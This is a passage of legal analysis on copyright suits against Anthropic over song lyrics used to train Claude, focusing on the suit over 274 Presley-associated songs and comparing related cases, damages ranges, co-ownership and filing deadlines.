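Ross had hoped that *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit decided in April 2026, would help its case. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes and had republished copyrighted technical standards that governments had made part of those codes. The court held that this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes copied the standards word for word, because its purpose was to tell people what the law was. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the owner of the standards failed to prove that UpCodes took over its market. At the June hearing, by contrast, Ross conceded that "at some level" its product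 and Westlaw's were the same to a user.

The same appeals court thus favored a defendant that republished whole documents and ruled against one that never showed its users the copied text. Judges who had tired of fair use probably would not have reached both results. The rulings differed because of purpose and market harm, and the evidence about Claude on both points is still in dispute.

Reactions to the Ross decision were predictably divided. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance wrote in the full title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got "merger" wrong and did fair use a disservice. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection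 is serious for a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but it would rarely help Anthropic with a song, since there are many ways to write about a broken heart.

The decision does not bind Judge Lee, who must follow the Ninth Circuit, and the Supreme Court could still review it. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) relays Ross's statement that it intends to seek review, although PayAuthors had found no petition by early October. A petition is ordinarily due 90 days after the judgment, on December 28, but a party can ask for more time. The justices deny most petitions. They could also decide that a case about legal headnotes and non-generative software is a poor way to settle the law for chatbots.

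The federal government's view could influence that choice. During the appeal, Ross cited a Justice Department statement about AI to the Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support fair use, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

### The suits against Suno and Udio

In June 2024, the major record labels sued Suno and Udio, which generate finished recordings from text prompts. Neither case had produced a reported ruling on fair use by early November 2026. The cases concern recordings rather than the compositions at issue in the Claude suits, but rulings in them could clarify a good deal about market dilution. A listener can play a Suno song in place of a human one, but would need a tune and a singer to use a lyric from Claude the same way.

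Suno admits much of what the labels allege about its copying. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), the company's October answer to a second suit again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. It also admitted building its models by showing software millions of recordings. Suno pleads fair use and copyright misuse, the defense that an owner is using a copyright to control something the copyright does not cover.

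The first suit against Suno covers 560 recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the labels sued over 60,202 more on September 18, 2026, after the judge said those recordings belonged in a parallel case rather than an amended complaint. Suno wants to pause the second case until the judge decides fair use in the first. The deadline for the motions that could decide the first case is June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a fair-use ruling there is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

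The first Suno case also bears on the Presley owners' claim about access controls. Suno says the case may settle whether Section 1201 covers YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes it harder for outside software to find and download the underlying audio file. Anyone can play a YouTube video for free, so a ruling for the labels would suggest that the law can protect a barrier on a site that is open to the public. The Presley owners could cite that ruling against Anthropic to argue that Section 1201 also covers barriers on lyrics sites that are free to read but try to block automated copying.

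Sony has also filed a second suit in New York, apparently against Udio, after a judge refused to let it expand the first. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that the new suit involves thousands of recordings.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely for GEMA, a society that licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. GEMA had sued over nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", whose lyrics ChatGPT had returned in response to simple requests.

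The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Spreading the words across numerical parameters made no difference, because a user could get them back with a short prompt. The court also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The Next Web reports that the court treated those answers as communicating the songs to the public.

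OpenAI relied on Germany's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them by computer. The court rejected that defense because permanently memorizing a lyric goes beyond temporary copying for analysis. The rights holder had also opted out, as the exception allows. The judgment was not yet final when The Next Web described it after Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in August 2026.

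Publishers can use the ruling as an example of how a court might answer two open questions in the Claude cases: whether a model contains a copy of a song it has memorized, and who makes the copy when the song appears in an answer. But an American judge could agree with the Munich court on both and still rule for Anthropic. European countries excuse copying through lists of specific exceptions, and OpenAI lost because its copying did not fit the exception it relied on. US fair use is open-ended, so a judge who found a copy of "Don't Be Cruel" in Claude's weights would still have to consider why Anthropic made it and what harm it did.

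The Munich reasoning also applies only to songs that a model has memorized. If Claude cannot reproduce an obscure song from one of Presley's films, the ruling is much less useful to the song's owner. Even in Europe, courts have differed in how they treat models. A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" under British law because it did not store the photographs used to train it.

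### Licensing deals and the circularity objection

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music to it. Warner Music made similar deals with Udio and Suno the next month, and BMG reached an agreement with Suno in August 2026. Music companies cite such deals to show that a market for training licenses exists and that AI companies harm it by training without paying.

Anthropic objects, as Chhabria did, that this reasoning is circular. An owner is entitled to charge for training only if training requires permission, and that is what the court is trying to decide.

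In *Campbell*, the rap group 2 Live Crew had offered to pay for its parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the publisher refused. If the lost fee had counted as market harm, the offer would have helped defeat the group's fair-use defense. The Supreme Court instead counted only markets that creators would generally develop or license, and said that creators rarely license mockery of their own work.

The objection is strong but has limits. In the Texaco case, the Second Circuit answered that the reasoning is circular only if the chance to collect a fee decides the whole question. A court can count lost fees as one consideration when a working market exists or is likely to develop. The same court limited this rule in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), about Grateful Dead concert posters in a book on the band's history, holding that an owner cannot take over a transformative market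 simply by selling licenses in it. So the licensing deals cannot settle whether training on lyrics is fair, because their weight depends partly on whether the court considers the training transformative.

That helps explain why judges have disagreed about licensing. Bibas thought Ross's use was not transformative and counted the harm to a potential market for AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria thought training was highly transformative and refused to count lost license fees. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* explains that the parties in Ross argued on appeal about harm to an emerging market for training data. In March 2025, Judge Lee declined to define a licensing market before deciding fair use.

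The music deals have other weaknesses as evidence of what Anthropic should have paid. Suno and Udio signed several of them to end lawsuits, so the price covers the settlement as well as permission to use the music. A license may also give them recordings or the right to offer popular artists' voices, neither of which Claude needs to answer a question about lyrics. A license from a songwriter's publisher to a general chatbot company, signed without a lawsuit, would be much better evidence.

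An AI company might also pay for lyrics it could legally copy. LyricFind could sell a clean, complete and regularly updated file, which would save the AI company's engineers from scraping thousands of messy pages. That sale would show that lyrics have value to AI developers, even if training on them doesn't require permission. But part of the price would be for LyricFind's work preparing the file, so the deal would not show how much a songwriter's permission is worth.

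### More lawsuits, but few decisions

Anthropic's best reply to the claim that its defense is wearing thin is that the defense should be judged by court rulings, not by the filing of lawsuits. Both judges who ruled on training large language models in 2025 found it fair on the evidence before them. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in Bartz after losing over a pirated library, not over training. In the music cases, Judge Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on lyrics, and on November 4 the company won the dismissal of some claims in Concord II, though the publishers may try again. Ross lost, but it had built a direct competitor and did not use a generative model.

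There are also fewer separate disputes than suits. Concord II, the second Suno case and Sony's second New York case were each filed after a judge refused to let plaintiffs expand an existing suit. A single dispute can therefore appear twice in a list of AI lawsuits without any court having changed its view of fair use.

The three-year limit on copyright suits may explain some of the other filings. Round Hill sued two days before the third anniversary of *The Atlantic*'s article about Books3, and the suits by Sony and Warner and by the Presley owners also came within days of possible deadlines. The lawyers may have chosen these dates for other reasons, but owners who fear a deadline have to sue before they know whether the law will favor them.

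The Presley owners could also have a good financial reason to sue even if they believe Anthropic will probably win on fair use. Even a 5% chance of winning the $41.1 million maximum for infringement would be worth about $2 million before legal costs, more than twice what 274 works would bring at the Bartz settlement rate.

Still, the defense is less secure than it was in the summer of 2025. An appeals court has now rejected fair use for one kind of AI training, and Chhabria has explained how plaintiffs with better evidence could win against a generative model. The music publishers have given Lee some of that evidence. Some of her remarks at the October hearings favored the publishers and others favored Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to how she will rule. If she holds that training Claude on lyrics was not fair use, she will go further than the Third Circuit did in Ross, because Claude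 is a general-purpose generative model.

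## What a suit over one performer's catalog adds

The Presley case is at least the seventh music suit against Anthropic. The independent publisher Reservoir Media sued two days earlier over 853 songs, including some by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026). Reservoir may be the unnamed "music holdings company" that Law360 mentions.

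The claims in the table are allegations. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each sum is the number of listed songs multiplied by $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement.

| Suit and date | Plaintiffs | Works | Claims | Individual defendants | Claude outputs in the record | Sum at stake | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concord I, Oct. 18, 2023 | Universal, Concord, ABKCO | 499 | Infringement, CMI | None | Lyrics to all 499, in the publishers' tests | $74.9 million | Fair use argued in October 2026, no ruling |
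| Concord II, Jan. 28, 2026 | The same publishers | 20,517 | Infringement, torrenting, CMI | Amodei, Mann | None in the complaint, Anthropic says | $3.08 billion | Some claims dismissed Nov. 4, with leave to amend |
| BMG, Mar. 17, 2026 | BMG | 493 | Infringement, torrenting, CMI | None | Six, all from 2023, Anthropic says | $74 million | Hearing on partial dismissal Feb. 24, 2027 |
| Round Hill, Aug. 17, 2026 | Six Round Hill companies | 500, as a sample | Infringement, access controls, CMI | None | Rewrites of three songs | $75 million for the sample, $1 billion by its own estimate | No response reported |
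| Sony and Warner, Aug. 28, 2026 | 35 publishing companies | "Tens of thousands" | Infringement, torrenting, CMI | Amodei, Mann | Six songs named, no text quoted | At least $3 billion if the list has 20,000 songs | No response reported |
| Reservoir, Oct. 21, 2026 | Reservoir and two UK affiliates | 853 | Infringement, access controls, CMI | None | Remade songs | $128 million | No response by Oct. 22 |
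| Presley songs, Oct. 23, 2026 | Authentic Brands unit, two publishers, family trusts, one individual | 274 | Infringement, access controls, CMI | None | Rewrites, no copied Presley lyric reported | $41.1 million, or nearly $50 million with the other claims | No answer by Oct. 28 |

### No new claim

Richard Busch filed the Presley owners' suit with the same three claims he had brought for Round Hill in August. Reservoir had also brought those claims, two days before the Presley suit.

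Much of the evidence also comes from other plaintiffs. The Bartz plaintiffs exposed the LibGen downloads, and the publishers in Concord I obtained the internal records about extraction tools. On September 22, 2026, those publishers refiled a fuller public version of their summary judgment motion, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Any later plaintiff can now quote evidence that Universal and Concord spent almost three years gathering, which makes a small suit cheaper to start.

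Grouping the songs by performer has no legal effect, since each composition has its own copyright. A claim that depended on Presley himself would concern his voice or likeness. Tennessee's 2024 law against unauthorized voice imitation is named the ELVIS Act, but it doesn't apply here because Claude's answers are text.

Presley's fame makes his hits good candidates for an output claim, because Claude is more likely to have memorized them, but it weakens any argument about market dilution. The 274 songs also come from many writers, so they do not share one lyrical style that Claude could imitate.

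The claim about access controls could add more to the law, because the Concord, BMG and Sony suits do not include it. A ruling on whether a lyrics site's CAPTCHA counts as an access control would matter to companies that collect web text. But Round Hill's earlier suit may produce that ruling first.

One of the Presley plaintiffs may already have lost a fair-use case over rewritten lyrics. In 2003 Abilene Music, apparently the same publisher, was suing Sony's record company because the rapper Ghostface Killah had opened a song with altered lines from "What a Wonderful World". A federal judge in New York ruled that the new lines were a parody and therefore fair use. That precedent would help Anthropic if a user had asked Claude to mock a Presley song. It helps much less with a request to update one "for a modern audience", because such an update doesn't comment on the original.

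### What the later rulings could do to the Presley complaint

No judge has applied the November 4 order in Concord II or the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe v. GitHub* to the Presley case, so their effect on it can only be inferred.

Law360's summary of the November order doesn't give the judge's reasons. If the judge dismissed the output claim for lack of an example, the Presley owners have a similar problem, because the one exchange they describe concerns rewritten songs and may come from Round Hill's complaint.

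The owners can try to fix this without a judge's permission, because federal rules let a plaintiff amend a complaint once within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss. They could read Anthropic's motion, test Claude on their own songs and attach the results to an amended complaint. If they still had nothing to attach, it would be fair to suspect that the guardrails work for Presley's songs.

The date of each example will also matter. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic's motion against BMG challenges the output claim only for models released after October 2023. Earlier models had weaker guardrails and are the most likely to have recited a lyric. But the Presley owners sued on October 23, 2026, so answers from before October 23, 2023 fall outside the basic three-year limit on copyright suits. The examples that are easiest to find are therefore the most open to a defense that the suit came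 too late, while recent ones are within the limit but harder to get.

*GitHub* should weaken the CMI claim less, because the Presley owners mainly allege that Anthropic removed credits while extracting text for training, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule on that theory.

The November order could be more dangerous to the CMI claim. If the judge accepted Anthropic's argument that lyrics without music are not a complete composition, the same reasoning would apply to the lyrics pages in the Presley complaint.

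Neither ruling concerns access controls. The owners' least valuable claim may therefore be stronger at the pleading stage than their other claim under the same 1998 law.

### What 274 songs are worth

For infringement alone, the highest possible damages for the Presley songs are 200 times the lowest. The table compares this range with the ranges in other suits. It also includes a column calculated at roughly $3,000 per work, the figure that Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic* gives for the Bartz settlement.

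| Suit | Works | Minimum, $750 each | Bartz rate, about $3,000 | Maximum if not willful, $30,000 | Maximum if willful, $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presley songs | 274 | $205,500 | $822,000 | $8.22 million | $41.1 million |
| BMG | 493 | $369,750 | $1.48 million | $14.8 million | $74 million |
| Concord I | 499 | $374,250 | $1.5 million | $15 million | $74.9 million |
| Concord II | 20,517 | $15.4 million | $61.6 million | $616 million | $3.08 billion |

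The owners would get $41.1 million only if they proved that Anthropic willfully infringed all 274 songs and a jury awarded the maximum for each, which is very unlikely. If they proved ordinary infringement for half the songs and the jury awarded the Bartz rate, the seven plaintiffs would share $411,000.

Even the Bartz rate may be too high here, because Anthropic agreed to it in a case about pirated books. The Presley owners can make a similar piracy argument only for songs in torrented books, and they have not yet shown how many of the 274 songs were in those books.

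The Copyright Act lets a judge order the losing side to pay the winner's reasonable attorney's fees, so a suit worth a few hundred thousand dollars can still make sense. But the owners could have to pay Anthropic's fees if they lose. In *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994), after the singer John Fogerty had beaten a claim that he copied one of his own earlier songs, the Supreme Court held that courts should treat winning defendants the same as winning plaintiffs when deciding whether to award fees. Anthropic's fees for a full trial could easily exceed the minimum award.

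The Presley suit adds little to Anthropic's potential liability. Its songs are 1.2% of the 23,136 works covered by the six suits with exact song lists, counting any duplicates twice.

### One song, several publishers

Songwriters who write a song together usually own it jointly, and each can sign with a different publisher. "Can't Help Falling in Love" had three writers, so three families or companies could own shares of it even before anyone sells one. Each owner has an interest in the whole song rather than in a particular verse.

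Any co-owner can sue without the others, but a company that only collects royalties for an owner may not be able to. In *Tresóna v. Burbank High School* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a licensing company's claims over three songs because it had obtained its rights from only some of the co-owners. Anthropic can cite that decision as a reason to examine each plaintiff's documents. The family trusts should be able to sue if they inherited actual shares of a copyright.

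The songs are old enough that Anthropic can also check whether their copyrights were renewed. Under US law, a song copyrighted before 1964 entered the public domain unless its owner renewed the copyright in its 28th year. "Don't Be Cruel" dates from 1956, so its renewal was due in 1984. If that renewal was valid, the song is protected until the end of 2051. Publishers almost certainly renewed the biggest hits on time, but they may have missed a minor film song.

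#### Overlap with the other suits

Presley recorded roughly 700 songs, and companies outside this case own many of them. Sony and Warner's complaint includes "Here Comes Santa Claus", which he sang on his 1957 Christmas album. Another plaintiff in that suit, Combine Music, published "Burning Love", one of his last big hits. Settling with the Presley owners would therefore not end all of Anthropic's disputes over songs he sang.

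Authentic Brands has a closer connection to Universal, whose publishing company announced a deal in 2022 to administer Authentic Brands' Presley songs worldwide. If the deal is still in force, Universal may have put some of those songs on its own list of 20,517. Comparing the lists attached to the two complaints would show which titles appear on both. Authentic Brands hired its own lawyer and did not join Universal's second suit. This may be because the administration deal leaves lawsuits to the owner, or because Universal left the Presley songs off its list.

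BMG is suing over "What a Wonderful World", which Abilene Music at least once owned in part. Abilene's own suit is limited to songs Presley recorded, so it leaves this one out. If Abilene still owns its share, it will need another case, or an agreement with BMG, to recover anything for its most famous song.

#### How many awards for one song

The Copyright Act allows one statutory award per work in an action, however many people own the work. If three equal co-owners of a song sue together and win the maximum, they share $150,000, or $50,000 each. If they sue separately, each can ask for $150,000, and Anthropic could face $450,000 for the same lyric.

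A judge would probably dislike that result and could choose a lower figure for each case. But combining the cases might not solve the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Hall v. Hall* (2018) that consolidated lawsuits generally keep their separate identities. Plaintiffs could therefore argue that each is still its own "action".

Anthropic could not treat the Presley catalog as one work, though. The writers published these songs separately, and each can earn money by itself.

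Split ownership also complicates a settlement. A co-owner can normally grant a nonexclusive license to the whole song without asking the others, as long as it shares the proceeds with them, so Anthropic might be able to buy future permission from just one owner. But music publishers often agree to license only their own shares, and one owner's license generally can't end another owner's claim over past copying. Anthropic would need to settle with all of a song's owners to resolve every claim over it.

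### Filing dates and the three-year limit

The court had set the fair-use motions in Concord I for October 21. Reservoir sued that day, and the Presley owners sued two days later. The Presley suit was probably not a response to anything that happened on October 21. Judge Lee had not ruled on the motions and was still questioning Anthropic about fair use a week after the Presley owners sued. Lawyers would also normally need more than two days to prepare a 28-page complaint and trace the ownership of 274 songs.

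The third anniversary of Concord I is a better explanation. If music publishers should have known about Claude's use of lyrics from October 18, 2023, when that suit began, the three-year filing period ended on Sunday, October 18, 2026, so the deadline moved to Monday, October 19. Reservoir filed two days after that deadline and the Presley owners four days after it. Lawyers worried about this date would presumably have filed before it, so these lawyers may have been counting from a slightly later event, such as the first press coverage their clients saw.

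Anthropic has already used this defense in other cases, arguing that the three-year limit bars the amended claims of authors who opted out of the Bartz settlement, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. A proposed class action generally pauses the limitation period for people in the class, which could help authors whose books Bartz covered. The Presley owners mostly lack this response because the Bartz class was about books, so it probably did not pause the period for a claim over a song, even one printed in a pirated songbook.

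In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a copyright owner with a timely claim can recover damages no matter how long ago the infringement happened. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the period for filing suit starts when the owner discovers the infringement. Warner Chappell, the losing defendant in that case, now benefits from the rule as a plaintiff against Anthropic.

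Even if Anthropic proved that the Presley owners sued too late over some infringements, their damages might not fall much, because one timely infringement is enough for an award on a song. The owners can still seek the full amount if they can prove that Anthropic copied their lyrics for a model from 2025 or 2026 and fair use does not excuse the copying. Anthropic could use the lateness defense more effectively against the 2021 LibGen downloads. That could hurt the owners, because those downloads are the part of their case closest to Bartz.

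### Whether one judge will hear the suits

Judge Lee was presiding over Concord I, Concord II and BMG's case at the end of August, according to a litigation map by ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026). Reservoir named the Concord and BMG cases as related when it sued. Coverage up to early November 2026 did not report an order sending the Presley, Round Hill, Sony or Reservoir case to her.

In this court, two cases are related if they involve substantially the same parties, property or events and if separate judges would probably duplicate work or reach conflicting results. The judge with the earliest case decides whether they are related, so Lee would decide for any music case that a party asks to connect to Concord I. She would have good reason to take the Presley case because, although the plaintiffs and most of the songs are different, it involves the same defendant, the same model and many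 of the same allegations about training data.

Related cases share a judge but remain separate. Lee could still coordinate evidence gathering so that Anthropic's engineers testify once instead of seven times. She has already suggested trying representative songs first in Concord II. The 274 songs in the Presley case are few enough for something close to a full trial, and the case could show how judges and juries treat old hits with complicated ownership.

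Whichever judge hears their case, the Presley song owners could benefit from a ruling against Anthropic in Concord I without being formally bound by a ruling for it, because they are not parties to that case. A judge who heard both cases would probably still reach the same conclusion on the same facts. If Anthropic loses, the owners could ask the court to hold it to the result. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), but said a judge should normally refuse it to a plaintiff who could easily have joined the earlier case. The owners would also need a final decision on an issue that is the same in both cases. A finding about how Anthropic trained Claude might qualify, but a finding that Claude recited "Roar" would not prove that it recited "All Shook Up".

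### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, three days after the Presley owners sued, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned stock market listing with the US securities regulator. Its list of risks runs to nearly 100 pages. According to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges a risk of copyright liability and also defends its use of training data in good faith as fair use. It tells investors that courts in the US and elsewhere have not "authoritatively resolved" how certain copyright doctrines apply to AI training.

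That sentence also covers open-source software licenses and doesn't mention any music suit. It is more cautious than Anthropic's deputy general counsel was in July, when she said that Judge Alsup's fair-use ruling "remains the law today". A company has to be much more careful with investors than with reporters, so the prospectus is the better guide to how secure Anthropic thinks its defense is.

Anthropic could use the wording to argue that a company with a sincere belief about an unsettled question is not infringing willfully, which would limit damages to $30,000 per song. The owners could use it to argue that Anthropic knew it might be infringing and continued anyway. A jury would probably care more about what Anthropic's founders wrote when they downloaded the books in 2021 than about what its lawyers wrote in 2026.

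The Presley suit alone is too small to require a description in a prospectus. Under US securities rules, a company can generally leave out a suit for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and other assets it expects to use within about a year. The $41.1 million would exceed that level only if Anthropic's current assets were below $411 million, which is implausible for a company that agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

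However, the rules require companies to add together suits that raise largely the same issues. The maximums in the comparison table total about $6.5 billion, counting Round Hill's sample and 20,000 songs for Sony and Warner. The Presley suit is about 0.6% of that total, so it gives investors another case to read about but adds hardly any financial risk.

### Publicity or necessity

The Presley suit arguably adds only pressure and publicity. Anthropic told Fortune in August that Sony and Warner were "recycling allegations", and that description fits this suit at least as well. Presley's name brought the suit worldwide coverage, although the damages would be among the smallest in any of these cases. The request to destroy copies in Claude's models is useful mainly as leverage.

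The contrary argument is that smaller owners have to sue if they want to be paid, because none of the seven suits in the comparison table is a class action. In Bartz, which was a class action, three authors represented the rest, so authors who had never hired a lawyer could claim about $3,000 per book. A settlement with Universal would pay only Universal and its co-plaintiffs. The Luigi Creatore trust would get nothing unless it had its own claim or an agreement with someone who did, and its three-year period for filing suit would keep running while it waited.

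This second argument is a more convincing explanation for the suit. It also fits the timing of the Round Hill and Reservoir suits, which were filed near possible deadlines too.

The smaller owners waited nearly three years while Universal and Concord paid for most of the work, then sued when further delay became dangerous. "Smaller" describes the family trusts much better than it describes Authentic Brands.

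The suit mainly burdens Anthropic by adding seven plaintiffs, some of whom own only part of a song, which makes it harder to end the disputes through a few large settlements. Anthropic could use this in its fair use defense by arguing that no developer could find and pay every owner of every lyric. The publishers would answer that developers could buy lyrics in bulk from LyricFind or Musixmatch.
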